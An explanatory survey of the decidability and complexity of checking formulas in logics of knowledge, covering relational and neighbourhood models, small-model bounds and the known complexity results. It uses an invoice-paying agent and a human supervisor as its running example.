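# Decidability and Complexity of Checking What AI Agents Know and Can Do

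## The two questions, the two kinds of model and how difficulty is measured

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and information. It extends propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", with an operator K_i for each agent i. The formula K_i φ means that agent i knows φ. An agent may be a person, a robot, a program or a processor in a network. Philosophers developed epistemic logic to analyse what it means to know something. Computer scientists adopted it because many requirements on systems with several parts concern who has which information. A payment program should pay only if it knows that it has permission. In a security protocol, two parties should learn something that an eavesdropper does not. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes a card puzzle of this sort. Alice and Betty each hold three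 of seven cards, and Eve holds the seventh. Alice and Betty can tell each other their hands by public announcement without revealing them to Eve, who hears everything.

Once an engineer has written such a requirement as a formula, a computer can in principle test it. The test is decidable if a program can carry it out for every formula, and its complexity is how much time and memory it takes. Both depend heavily on the task. Testing one formula against one small, fully specified system is easy. Finding out whether any system could make the formula true is usually much harder, and for some richer languages no program can do it for every formula.

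### A payment and three worlds

Consider a program, agent a, that pays invoices, and a human supervisor, s, who approves them. Let p stand for "the payment is approved" and m for "the agent received the approval message". The network sometimes loses messages, and nobody sends an approval message without an approval. That leaves three possible situations, or worlds:

- w1: p and m are both true.
- w2: p is true and m is false, because the message got lost.
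- w3: p and m are both false.

The agent observes only m and the supervisor observes only p.

A description of this kind is a relational model, often called a Kripke model after the logician Saul Kripke. It consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic propositions are true at each world, and, for each agent, a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. An agent "considers possible" any world that fits the information it has, whether or not it has deliberated about that world. The agent has received no message at w2 or w3, so its relation links each of these worlds to itself and to the other. It links w1 only to itself. The supervisor's relation links w1 and w2, where p is true, to themselves and to each other, and links w3 only to itself.

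The formula K_i φ, which means that agent i knows φ, is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that agent i considers possible at w. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

At w1, the agent considers only w1 possible, and p is true there, so K_a p is true and the agent knows that the payment is approved. The supervisor knows that the agent knows this if K_s K_a p is true at w1. That requires K_a p to be true at both w1 and w2, since the supervisor considers both possible. But at w2 the agent considers w3 possible, where p is false, so K_a p is false at w2. K_s K_a p is therefore false at w1, which means that the supervisor, who gave the approval, does not know that the agent knows about it.

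An acknowledgement from the agent would close this gap but leave another one level up, because the agent would not know whether the acknowledgement had arrived. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe the same sequence with a dinner date that Ann e-mails to Bob, and advise the two to phone instead. A phone call gives them common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a relational model, φ is common knowledge at w if it is true at every world reachable from w in one or more steps along the agents' links, in any order. At w1, p is not common knowledge, because the supervisor's link leads to w2 and the agent's link leads from there to w3, where p is false.

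K_a p is true at w1 only because the model has no world in which the message arrives without an approval, since the story rules out forged messages. If we add a fourth world, w4, where m is true and p is false, K_a p becomes false at w1, because the agent observes only m and cannot tell w1 from w4. The calculation is correct for either model, but no calculation inside a model can determine which one fits the actual payment system.

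Both relations in the example are equivalence relations, so each sorts the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The logic of all such models is S5. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ, and an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not. Other conditions on the relations give other notions of knowledge. In *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1995) imagine a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son takes drugs. If the son does take them, Fred does not consider the actual world possible, and he "knows" something false. Many philosophers would call that belief. Fagin and colleagues hold that the appropriate notion of knowledge depends on the application.

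### Truth in one model and truth in some model

Model checking is the question of whether a formula is true at a given world of a given model. The steps above were model checking by hand. It suits an engineer who wants to know whether a design meets a requirement. Suppose the agent pays exactly when the message has arrived. The requirement that it pay only if it knows of the approval then becomes m → K_a p. This formula is true at all three worlds, at w1 because K_a p is true there and at w2 and w3 because m is false. A second possible requirement, that every approved payment go out, becomes p → m, which is false at w2.

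Satisfiability is the question of whether some model of a given kind makes a formula true at some world. The input is the formula alone. K_a p ∧ ¬K_s K_a p is satisfiable because it is true at w1. The answer can depend on the kind of model. For example, K_a p ∧ ¬p is satisfiable in relational models in general, where Fred's predicament can occur, but not in S5 models, where the agent at any world considers that world possible. A designer can use a satisfiability test to find out whether a list of requirements contradicts itself before anyone builds the system.

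A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model of the given kind. It is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a program that decides satisfiability also decides validity. Fagin and colleagues mention a use for checking validity. If φ is the conjunction of everything people have told a knowledge base, then a statement ψ follows from that information exactly when φ → ψ is valid.

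### The labelling algorithm

Model checking has a simple algorithm, which works from the smallest parts of the formula outwards. Given a finite model M and a formula φ:

1. List the subformulas of φ, shortest first, so that φ itself comes last.
2. Take them in that order and label every world with the subformula or with its negation, whichever is true there. For a basic proposition, read the value off the model. For a negation or a conjunction, look at the labels the world already has. For K_i ψ, follow agent i's links from the world, and attach the label K_i ψ if every world at the other end has the label ψ.
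3. Look up the label for φ at the world in question.

Run on the payment model with the formula K_a p ∧ ¬K_s K_a p, the algorithm produces these labels, row by row:

| Subformula | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| K_a p | true | false | false |
| K_s K_a p | false | false | false |
| ¬K_s K_a p | true | true | true |
| K_a p ∧ ¬K_s K_a p | true | false | false |

To see how long this takes, let the size of the model, ‖M‖, be the number of worlds plus the total number of linked pairs across all agents. A pair has a direction, and in S5 every world has a link to itself, so a group of two worlds contributes four pairs and a group of one contributes one. Each of the two relations in the example therefore has five pairs, and ‖M‖ = 3 + 5 + 5 = 13. Let |φ| be the number of symbols in the formula, counting K_a as one and ignoring brackets. In the example, |φ| = 7.

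A formula has at most as many subformulas as symbols, so the algorithm makes at most |φ| rounds, and it makes five in the example. A round for a basic proposition, a negation or a conjunction visits each world once. A round for K_i ψ visits each world and follows each of agent i's pairs once. The work in each round is therefore at most a constant times ‖M‖, and the total is at most a constant times ‖M‖ × |φ|, which for the payment model is a constant times 91. This is Proposition 3.2.1 in Fagin and colleagues. The number of agents affects the bound only through the size of the model. Common knowledge takes a little more work because a round must find every world from which some chain of links leads to a world without the label ψ, but an ordinary graph search does this, so the running time stays polynomial.

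The bound rests on three assumptions. First, the model must be finite, because there is no general procedure for checking infinite models and in general no way even to write them down. Second, the program must be able to look up in constant time whether a basic proposition is true at a world. This fails in a chess example from Fagin and colleagues, where the worlds are board positions and the proposition is "white can win from this position". Working out whether that proposition is true may be the hardest part of the check. Third, the time the program takes to find the links leaving a world must be proportional to the number of links.

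Measuring running time against the number of worlds is natural when the model is a labelled graph in the computer's memory, but less so when the engineer has only a system's source code. Forty yes-or-no variables can generate 2^40 worlds, about a trillion, so a running time proportional to the number of worlds is exponential in the length of the succinct description the engineer wrote.

### Neighbourhood models

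In a relational model, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience. No program with limited computing time has this property, and neighbourhood models do not require it. They keep the worlds but replace the links with a list N_i(w) of sets of worlds for each agent i and world w. Each set represents the proposition that is true at exactly the worlds in it. K_i φ is true at w exactly when the set of all worlds where φ is true is a member of N_i(w).

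In the payment example, m is true at the set {w1} and p at the set {w1, w2}. Suppose N_a(w1) contains only the set {w1}. Then at w1 the agent knows m but not p, even though p is true wherever m is, so it has the message but has not drawn the conclusion. The agent is the same as in the relational model if its list contains every set that includes all the worlds it considers possible. At w1 there are four such sets: {w1}, {w1, w2}, {w1, w3} and {w1, w2, w3}.

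The labelling algorithm needs only a small change. In the round for K_i ψ, the program collects the worlds labelled ψ and checks whether that set is on each world's list. With n worlds, a list can contain up to 2^n sets, so a neighbourhood model can be far larger than a relational model with the same worlds.

### Decidability, complexity classes and completeness

A question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer, whatever the input. Model checking on finite models is decidable because the labelling algorithm does it. Satisfiability is not obviously decidable. A program could label finite models one by one and halt when it found one that made the formula true, but if there were none, it would run forever. To make it always halt, we need a small-model bound, which is a size limit, computable from the formula's length, such that any satisfiable formula has a model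 within the limit.

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a decidable problem by how much time or memory an algorithm needs as the length n of the input grows. "Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of n, such as n^3, and "exponential" means at most 2 raised to such a power, such as 2^(n^3).

| Class | What suffices to solve the problems in it |
|---|---|
| P | polynomial time |
| NP | polynomial time, with guessing |
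| PSPACE | polynomial memory |
| EXPTIME | exponential time |
| NEXPTIME | exponential time, with guessing |
| EXPSPACE | exponential memory |

Guessing, or nondeterminism, means that an algorithm may choose between several next steps, and that it accepts an input if at least one sequence of choices leads to "yes". Satisfiability for propositional logic is the standard example of a problem in NP, because an algorithm can guess a truth value for each variable and then check the formula. No single guess seems to show that a formula is valid, that is, true under all truth values. Validity for propositional logic belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. P, PSPACE and EXPTIME are each the same as the class of their complements, because one can swap the answers "yes" and "no". With polynomial memory, algorithms that guess can solve only the problems that can also be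 solved without guessing.

Every class in the table contains the ones above it. The step from PSPACE to EXPTIME is perhaps the least obvious, because a program can reuse memory, so a bound on memory does not directly bound time. But a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible contents, and a program that returned to exactly the same state would loop forever, so any program that halts must do so within exponential time.

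A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Showing that a problem is complete for a class measures its difficulty about as exactly as present methods allow, and most results on logics of knowledge show this.

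These complexity results concern the worst case. Fagin and colleagues write of these logics that one cannot hope for automatic theorem provers that are guaranteed to work well on all inputs. A prover may still work well on the formulas that engineers write. Propositional satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, yet industrial solvers routinely handle very large instances of it.

### Which classes are provably different

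Diagonal arguments from the 1960s and 1970s prove that P ≠ EXPTIME, that NP ≠ NEXPTIME and that PSPACE ≠ EXPSPACE. At least one of the steps from P through NP and PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore be a strict increase, but the arguments do not establish which. Lower bounds for the logics of knowledge are therefore either unconditional or conditional. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For a PSPACE-complete problem, this conclusion depends on assuming that P ≠ PSPACE, and for an NP-complete problem, on assuming that P ≠ NP.

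In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved a series of long-open conjectures in complexity theory and refuted others, but they did not settle P versus NP. Lance Fortnow still described it as open on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, and told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. On 23 November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. In response, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Neither post lists a separation of NP from PSPACE or of PSPACE from EXPTIME. They do mention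 Yupan Liu's new proof that QIP(2) = PSPACE, but this result characterises PSPACE through two-message quantum proofs and does not separate it from its neighbouring classes.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch gives completeness as one reason to believe P ≠ NP even in a year when so many conjectures were disproved. If propositional satisfiability were in P, then everything in NP would be. About two years earlier, he had noted that the conjecture about 3SUM (the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) had no such support, only some fifteen to twenty problems that are either all as hard as conjectured or all easier. The 3SUM conjecture was disproved in October 2026.

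One of the autumn's refutations affects how to read an NP-completeness result. The exponential-time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, which is satisfiability for propositional formulas in a simple standard form, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n · log log n / √(log n). The resulting running time is less than exponential but far more than polynomial, so the completeness results still stand.

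The gain also appears very slowly as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97 when n is a million. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical solvers. The gain also doesn't carry over automatically to other problems in NP. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A formula about knowledge would also have to be translated into 3-SAT before it could benefit.

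## Relational models and small-model bounds, 1977 to 1992

In the basic logic of knowledge, every satisfiable formula φ has a model with at most 2^|φ| worlds. This bound has a short proof and makes satisfiability decidable, but searching all models up to that size is impractical. Ladner (1977), in *The computational complexity of provability in systems of modal propositional logic*, determined how much this can be improved for the standard single-agent logics. Halpern and Moses (1985), in *A Guide to the Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, extended the analysis to several agents and common knowledge, and published the full version in 1992.

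The logics differ in what they require of the agents' relations. The basic logic, K, requires nothing. In T every world links to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true. S4 adds transitivity (if w links to v and v to u, then w links to u), so an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. S5 adds that agents know what they do not know. KD45 is a logic of belief in which agents have full insight into their own beliefs and never believe a contradiction, but can be wrong, as Fred was about his son.

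### Folding a model down to 2^|φ| worlds

In any model, finite or infinite, where φ is true at some world, we can group the worlds by which subformulas of φ are true at them. Since φ has at most |φ| subformulas, there are at most 2^|φ| groups.

The groups become the worlds of a new model. A basic proposition in φ is true at a group if it is true at the group's members. Agent i's relation links group A to group B if, for every subformula K_i ψ of φ that is true at A's members, ψ is true at B's members.

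It remains to show that each subformula has the same truth value at a group as it had at the group's members. For basic propositions this holds by definition, and for negations and conjunctions it follows from the same result for the shorter formulas inside them. For K_i ψ, suppose first that it was true at the members of a group A. Then ψ is true at every group to which A links, by the definition of the links, so K_i ψ is true at A. Now suppose that K_i ψ was false at some member w of A. Then w had a link to a world v where ψ was false. Everything agent i knew at w was true at v, so A links to v's group. Since ψ is false at that group, K_i ψ is false at A. Because φ is a subformula of itself, it is true at the group containing the world where it was originally true.

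*Completeness and Complexity* gives a variant of this proof that builds a model instead of starting from one. The worlds are the largest sets of subformulas and negated subformulas that the axioms of K do not refute. The variant also shows that every valid formula is derivable from these axioms.

In the payment model, let φ be K_a p ∧ ¬K_s K_a p, which is true at w1. Suppose the model also recorded an invoice number, so that it contained a million copies of each of the three worlds. Because φ does not mention invoice numbers, folding brings the model back to three worlds, but it changes the links. K_a p is true at w1, so w1 now links for agent a to every world where p is true, including w2. As before, w2 links to w3, but w1 does not. At w1, agent a therefore knows p without knowing that it knows p, which K allows but S4 and S5 do not.

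For S5 the repair is to link two groups for agent i exactly when the same subformulas of the form K_i ψ are true in both. This always gives an equivalence relation, and the rest of the proof still works. In the example it restores the agent's original links, but the supervisor's links still change. The only K_s subformula of φ is K_s K_a p, which is false everywhere, so all three worlds now link to one another for the supervisor. As a result, the supervisor no longer knows at w1 that the payment was approved, as it did in the original model. Folding is guaranteed to preserve only the truth values of φ's subformulas, and K_s p is not one of them. Similar adjustments work for S4 and KD45, T needs none, and the bound is 2^|φ| in every case.

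This bound makes satisfiability decidable. A procedure can list all models with at most 2^|φ| worlds, using only the agents and propositions in φ, run the labelling algorithm on each, and answer "yes" if φ is true at any world in any of them. The formula in the example has seven symbols, so the bound is 128 worlds. Each of the two agents has 128² = 16,384 possible pairs of worlds, and p can be true or false at each world, so there are 2^32,896 models with exactly 128 worlds, a number with about 9,900 digits.

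An algorithm that may guess needs to write down only one model, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. A method that *Completeness and Complexity* sets as an exercise does without guessing:

1. Write down every set that contains each subformula of φ or its negation and that treats "and" and "not" correctly. There are at most 2^|φ| such sets.
2. Link them as in the folded model.
3. Delete any set that contains ¬K_i ψ but has no i-link to a remaining set containing ¬ψ. Repeat until nothing more goes.

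The formula is satisfiable exactly when a set containing φ remains at the end. Every round but the last deletes at least one set, so the procedure takes exponential time.

Not every logic has these properties. The same chapter translates formulas about knowledge into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", turning each K_i into a "for all". First-order logic as a whole has no computable small-model bound, and no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary first-order formula is valid.

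### One agent needs few worlds

With a single S5 agent, the bound falls from 2^|φ| to |φ|. Suppose φ is true at a world s. We can discard all worlds except those the agent considers possible at s, because no chain of links from s leads anywhere else. The remaining worlds all link to one another, so the agent knows the same things at each of them.

Next, for each subformula of the form K_a ψ that is false at s, we pick one world where ψ is false as a witness. We keep only s and the witnesses. Not every subformula of φ has the form K_a ψ, so there are fewer than |φ| witnesses and at most |φ| worlds remain.

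Every subformula keeps its truth value at the remaining worlds. As before, only K_a ψ needs an argument. If K_a ψ was true at one of these worlds, ψ was true at every world of the larger model, so it is true at all the remaining ones. If K_a ψ was false there, it was also false at s, because the agent knows the same things at every world. We therefore kept a world where ψ was false.

For a formula of 40 symbols, this bound is 40 worlds, while the general bound is about a trillion. An algorithm can guess the number of worlds and the truth value of each proposition at each world, which takes at most about |φ|² guesses. It can then run the labelling algorithm, which takes time proportional to |φ|³ because the model may have |φ|² links. Satisfiability for one-agent S5 is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes propositional satisfiability. Ladner's theorem is that it is NP-complete,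 so in terms of these classes, reasoning about what one such agent knows is no harder than reasoning about plain facts.

The argument also works for KD45, where the actual world may lie outside the set of worlds the agent considers possible, but the agent's beliefs are again the same at every world in that set.

Ladner's results showed that satisfiability is NP-complete for S5 but PSPACE-complete for K, T and S4. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, later traced this difference to the one axiom that S5 adds to S4, ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ. Adding this axiom to any one-agent logic between K and S4 makes satisfiability NP-complete. The lower complexity of S5 therefore depends on the axiom that philosophers have attacked more than any other in the system.

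### Why the argument fails for two agents

The witness argument relied on the agent knowing the same things at every world in the model. With two agents this is no longer true, and the proof fails even for the payment example.

We evaluate φ = K_a p ∧ ¬K_s K_a p at w1 again. The only "knows" subformula that is false at w1 is K_s K_a p, and w2 is a witness for it because K_a p is false at w2. But K_a p is false at w2 only because the agent considers w3 possible there. If we keep w1 and w2 but discard w3, p is true at both remaining worlds, so K_a p becomes true at w2, K_s K_a p becomes true at w1, and φ becomes false. We therefore also need w3, as a witness for K_a p at w2. With deeper nesting, w3 may need a witness too, and each witness may need several more, so the number of worlds can multiply at every level.

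### A short formula with an enormous model

This growth is not just a weakness of the proof. In K, even with one agent, some short formulas have only exponentially large models. Let q_1, …, q_n be propositions, and recall that ¬K_a ¬q means that the agent considers q possible. For each i from 0 to n − 1, let B_i be the conjunction of:

- ¬K_a ¬q_(i+1) ∧ ¬K_a q_(i+1), so that the agent considers it possible that q_(i+1) is true and possible that it is false;
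- (q_j → K_a q_j) ∧ (¬q_j → K_a ¬q_j) for every j from 1 to i, so that the values already chosen stay the same at the next world.

The tree formula is B_0 ∧ K_a B_1 ∧ K_a K_a B_2 ∧ …, ending with B_(n−1) preceded by n − 1 K_a operators. For n = 2, one model has a root, two worlds below it that differ on q_1, and two worlds below each of those that differ on q_2. Every combination of truth values for the n propositions must occur at some world n steps down, so any model has at least 2^n worlds. The formula's length grows only as n². For n = 20, the formula has about 2,650 symbols, and its models have more than a million worlds.

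Two S5 agents can produce the same effect. Links in S5 run in both directions, so a link alone does not show which way is down. The construction therefore adds propositions that record each world's depth and alternates between the agents, with agent a's links leading down from even to odd depths and agent b's from odd to even.

Large models alone do not make a problem hard, so Ladner's proof of hardness uses the tree to evaluate quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every value of q_1 there is a value of q_2 such that q_1 and q_2 are equal". Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. At a level for "for every", the translation still requires two worlds with opposite values. At a level for "there is", it requires only one world. At the bottom of the tree, it requires the part of the statement after the quantifiers to be true. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly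 when the quantified statement is true. In the example, the world with q_1 true needs a successor with q_2 true, and the world with q_1 false needs one with q_2 false. If the statement instead begins "there is a value of q_2 such that for every value of q_1", no tree satisfies the resulting formula.

With depth markers added, one translation works for every logic between K and S4, as *Complexity of Modal Logics* (Spaan, 1993) explains. If the quantified statement is true, the translated formula has an S4 model, so it is satisfiable in every logic in the range, because S4 is the strongest. If the statement is false, the formula has no model even in K, the weakest, so it is unsatisfiable in all of them. Satisfiability is therefore PSPACE-hard for each of these logics.

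### Searching one branch at a time

An algorithm can test the tree formula without ever storing the tree. Spaan describes a version of Ladner's procedure for K, which works on one world at a time:

1. Choose which subformulas of φ are to be true at the world, with φ among them, and check that the choice treats "and" and "not" correctly.
2. For each K_a ψ that is to be false, choose a set of formulas for a next world. It must contain ¬ψ and every χ for which K_a χ is true at the present world.
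3. Run the same test on that next world. When it succeeds, erase the world and reuse the memory for the next K_a ψ on the list.

Only formulas from inside a K_a operator matter at the next world, so the nesting gets shallower with every step and a branch is never longer than the formula. The procedure stores one yes-or-no mark per subformula for each world on the current branch, so its memory is at most proportional to |φ|². On the tree formula with n = 20, it holds at most 21 of the tree's more than two million worlds at once, and their marks fit into about seven kilobytes. The running time is still exponential, because the procedure has to visit the branches.

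A program can make the choices in steps 1 and 2 by trying all the possible sets in turn, using only a polynomial amount of memory. In S4, the program must also check for loops, because what an agent knows at one world it still knows at the next, so the formulas do not get simpler along the branch. Even with this check, polynomial memory is enough.

### The results for several agents and for common knowledge

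Together, the results of Ladner and of Halpern and Moses give the following picture for satisfiability.

| Logic | Number of agents | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| S5, KD45 | one | NP-complete |
| K, T, S4 | one or more | PSPACE-complete |
| S5, KD45 | two or more | PSPACE-complete |
| K, T with common knowledge | one or more | EXPTIME-complete |
| S4, S5, KD45 with common knowledge | two or more | EXPTIME-complete |
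| any row, with distributed knowledge added | as in that row | no change |

Validity is co-NP-complete in the top row and has the same complexity as satisfiability in the others. The table leaves out common knowledge for a single S4, S5 or KD45 agent because it is the same as knowledge in those logics, where a single link leads anywhere that a chain of the agent's links does.

Some cases in the PSPACE rows are easier. In K, a world needs at most one successor for each "knows" subformula that is false there, so a formula whose operators nest at most d deep has a tree model with at most about |φ|^d worlds. This bound is polynomial for any fixed d, so satisfiability drops to NP. The same holds for S5 with several agents. A requirement about what the supervisor knows about the agent's knowledge has depth two, and few requirements that engineers write go much deeper. One-agent formulas of the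 form K_a φ are also easier in S4, because they are satisfiable there exactly when they are satisfiable in S5. In a finite S4 model of such a formula, following the links eventually leads to a group of worlds that all link to one another and to no others. The formula is still true there, and the group by itself is an S5 model.

Distributed knowledge is what a group would know if its members pooled their information. A formula is distributed knowledge at w if it is true at every world that all members consider possible. At w2 in the payment model, the agent cannot rule out w3 and the supervisor cannot rule out w1, but w2 is the only world that both consider possible. Together they would know that the message got lost, although neither knows it alone. Halpern and Moses found that adding an operator for distributed knowledge does not change any entry in the table.

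Common knowledge makes formulas harder to check because it can force models to be much deeper. The bound on their size stays the same, since *Completeness and Complexity* proves the bound of 2^|φ| worlds for formulas with common knowledge as well. Without common knowledge, a formula with d nested operators can constrain only worlds within d steps. With it, a short formula can impose a condition on every reachable world. For example, a formula can treat n propositions as the digits of a binary counter and make it common knowledge that, until the counter is full, the agent considers a further world possible and the count there is one higher. With 20 propositions, this gives a chain of more than a million worlds. The search from the last section has to remember every fork it must return to, and there can be exponentially many forks along such a chain.

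The elimination method still works with a few more formulas on the list and an extra rule that deletes any set containing the negation of "ψ is common knowledge" if no chain of links leads from that set to one containing ¬ψ. The number of sets is still exponential, so the running time is too.

The matching lower bound comes from a logic for reasoning about programs. Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, proved that deciding satisfiability for formulas of length n in that logic takes time d^(n/log n) for some d > 1. Its formulas can describe what is true after a program has run any number of times. Handling any number of runs is algorithmically the same problem as handling any number of links between agents, and Halpern and Moses based their proof on this similarity. The bound does not depend on any unproved conjecture, so no polynomial-time algorithm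 can decide satisfiability for these logics with common knowledge.

Spaan studied the general effect of adding an operator for "at every reachable world" or "at every world of the model". Satisfiability then becomes EXPTIME-hard except in some trivial cases, and for certain logics it goes from NP-complete to undecidable. Combining several agents' separate logics without such an operator always preserves decidability, though the complexity can rise, as it does for S5.

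### Finite models, bounded models and polynomial models

It is easy to run together three properties that a logic may have:

- the finite model property, which means that every satisfiable formula has a finite model;
- a computable bound on the size of the smallest model;
- a polynomial bound on that size.

Each implies the ones above it. The finite model property does not by itself guarantee decidability, nor does a polynomial bound guarantee membership in NP, because there may be no way to recognise whether a model belongs to the intended class. Marx therefore treats this question, for finite models, as a separate decision problem in *Complexity of Modal Logic*. For K there is nothing to check, and for S5 a program only has to test whether each relation is an equivalence. For an arbitrary class of models the question can be undecidable.

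Spaan constructs an undecidable logic in which every satisfiable formula has a very small model. For each number i, she defines a class of models whose worlds form a finite line, each linked to the next. Either the last world links to itself or no world does, except in one line of i + 1 worlds where only the first links to itself. A formula φ_i is satisfiable on this exceptional line but on no line in the class for any other number. The logic allows exactly the lines in the classes for members of X, where X is a set of numbers that no algorithm can decide, such as the code numbers of the programs that eventually halt. Any satisfiable formula has a model with at most two more worlds than its nesting depth. But φ_i is satisfiable exactly when i belongs to X, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide X.

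The finite model property gives decidability if the logic also has a finite axiomatization, meaning that finitely many axioms and rules generate all its valid formulas. Two searches run in parallel can then decide whether a formula φ is valid. One generates all proofs from the axioms and stops if it reaches φ. The other generates all finite models, discards those whose links do not fit the axioms, and stops if it finds a world where φ is false. The first search eventually succeeds if φ is valid, and the second does if it is not, because ¬φ then has a finite model. If the list of axioms is infinite but a program can generate it, the first search still works. The second may not, because checking a finite model against the axioms one by one may never establish that it satisfies all of them.

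This argument gives no bound on running time, since nothing limits how long either search takes. A computable bound on model size limits the search if an algorithm can recognise models of the right kind. If the bound is polynomial and recognition takes polynomial time, as it does for one-agent S5, satisfiability is in NP. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Spaan notes that one could restrict S5 to models whose number of worlds belongs to some undecidable set. No algorithm could then recognise the permitted models, but the same formulas would be satisfiable as in S5, because any S5 model can be enlarged to a permitted size by adding duplicate worlds.

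### What a small model tells an engineer

A satisfiability test can check a property of all systems that meet a specification. Suppose the designer of the payment program has not yet drawn up a model but wants to be sure that an agent that has received the message knows of the approval. The designer can look for a counterexample by testing whether p ∧ K_a m ∧ ¬K_a p is satisfiable. This formula says that the payment is approved and the agent knows that the message arrived but does not know of the approval. One-agent S5 is enough for the formula, and the smallest model has two worlds: w1, where m and p are both true, and w4, where m is true and p is false because the message was forged. The earlier description of the network excluded w4, so the test shows that the design depends on the assumption that the message is not forged.

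If the designer adds K_a (m → p), so that the agent knows that no message arrives without an approval, the formula is no longer satisfiable. The agent knows m and knows that m implies p, so in every relational model it also knows p. This conclusion holds for systems of any size, including infinite ones, and the small-model bound lets a finite search establish it.

But the conclusion is conditional, and it does not show that the actual network and program meet the specification. Checking one particular system requires model checking, and the small-model bound does not help with that. A huge system can be reduced to 2^|φ| worlds only by grouping its worlds according to which subformulas of φ are true at each, and by the time the labelling algorithm has found this out, it has already answered the question.

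Specifications also often contain background rules, such as "nobody sends an approval message without an approval", that are meant to hold at every world, not only the actual one. Marx treats reasoning from such rules as the general case, and satisfiability as the special case with no rules. A rule that holds at every reachable world is common knowledge. If the rules themselves mention knowledge, for example that an agent always knows which messages it has received, exponentially deep models become possible again, and in the worst case the problem falls in the EXPTIME rows of the table.

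## Neighbourhood models and agents that miss consequences, since 1986

The designer's last formula was unsatisfiable because of a single inference, from m and m → p to p, which any program can make. But logical omniscience covers inferences of any length, and logical truths as well. Logical truths hold at every world, so every agent in a relational model knows them all, as Berto, Hawke and Özgün point out in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*. An agent that knows the rules of chess would know a strategy that never loses, if there is one, and an agent that knows the product of two very large primes would know the primes. Artemov and Kuznets (2014) use both examples in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* and note that neither people nor computers can do these things. The flaw is serious for security, because many protocols are safe only if an eavesdropper cannot work out something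 that follows logically from what it has overheard.

Dropping axioms from S5 does not stop agents from knowing every consequence of what they know. Even K, the weakest logic of relational models, contains the formula (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ, and K_a φ is valid in K whenever φ is. In 1986, Moshe Vardi therefore proposed changing the models. According to *Which Semantics for Neighbourhood Semantics?* (Areces and Figueira, 2009), he took up a semantics that Richard Montague and Dana Scott had introduced around 1970 in a different setting. Its models are the neighbourhood models defined earlier, which list the propositions an agent knows.

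### An agent that does not put two facts together

Suppose the payment agent has to check that the payment is approved (p) and that the invoice is genuine (q). There are four worlds. At world 1 only p is true, at world 2 both are, at world 3 only q is, and at world 4 neither is. The actual world is 2, and the agent's list there contains exactly two sets, {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

| Formula | Worlds where it is true | Does the agent know it at world 2? |
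|---|---|---|
| p | {1, 2} | yes |
| q | {2, 3} | yes |
| p ∧ q | {2} | no |
| p ∨ q | {1, 2, 3} | no |
| p ∨ ¬p | {1, 2, 3, 4} | no |

The agent has found the approval in one file and verified the invoice in another, but has not concluded that both hold. This affects how an engineer writes the requirement. At world 2, "pay only if K_a p ∧ K_a q" allows the payment, but "pay only if K_a(p ∧ q)" forbids it. The two requirements are equivalent in relational models.

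More strangely, the agent knows p but not p ∨ q. Areces and Figueira point out that the literature contains two truth conditions for K_a φ, and that authors do not always make clear which they are using. The strict condition, which Vardi introduced and the table follows, requires the set of worlds where φ is true to be on the list. The loose condition requires only that this set include some set on the list. With the same list and the loose condition, the agent knows p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬p, but still not p ∧ q.

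One form of omniscience remains under both conditions. The list contains sets of worlds, not sentences, so an agent that knows a sentence knows every sentence true at the same worlds. Our agent knows p, so it also knows (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q) and every other equivalent of p, however long. Artemov and Kuznets show how strong this is with two games. Suppose the rules of both games hold at every world, and an agent knows that a certain strategy in tic-tac-toe never loses. That sentence is true at all worlds. If a certain strategy in chess never loses, the sentence stating this is also true at all worlds, so the agent knows it too. *Reasoning About Knowledge* already counted closure under logical equivalence as a form of omniscience, and *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) examines it as a problem for logics of ignorance.

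### A procedure that adds worlds only to tell formulas apart

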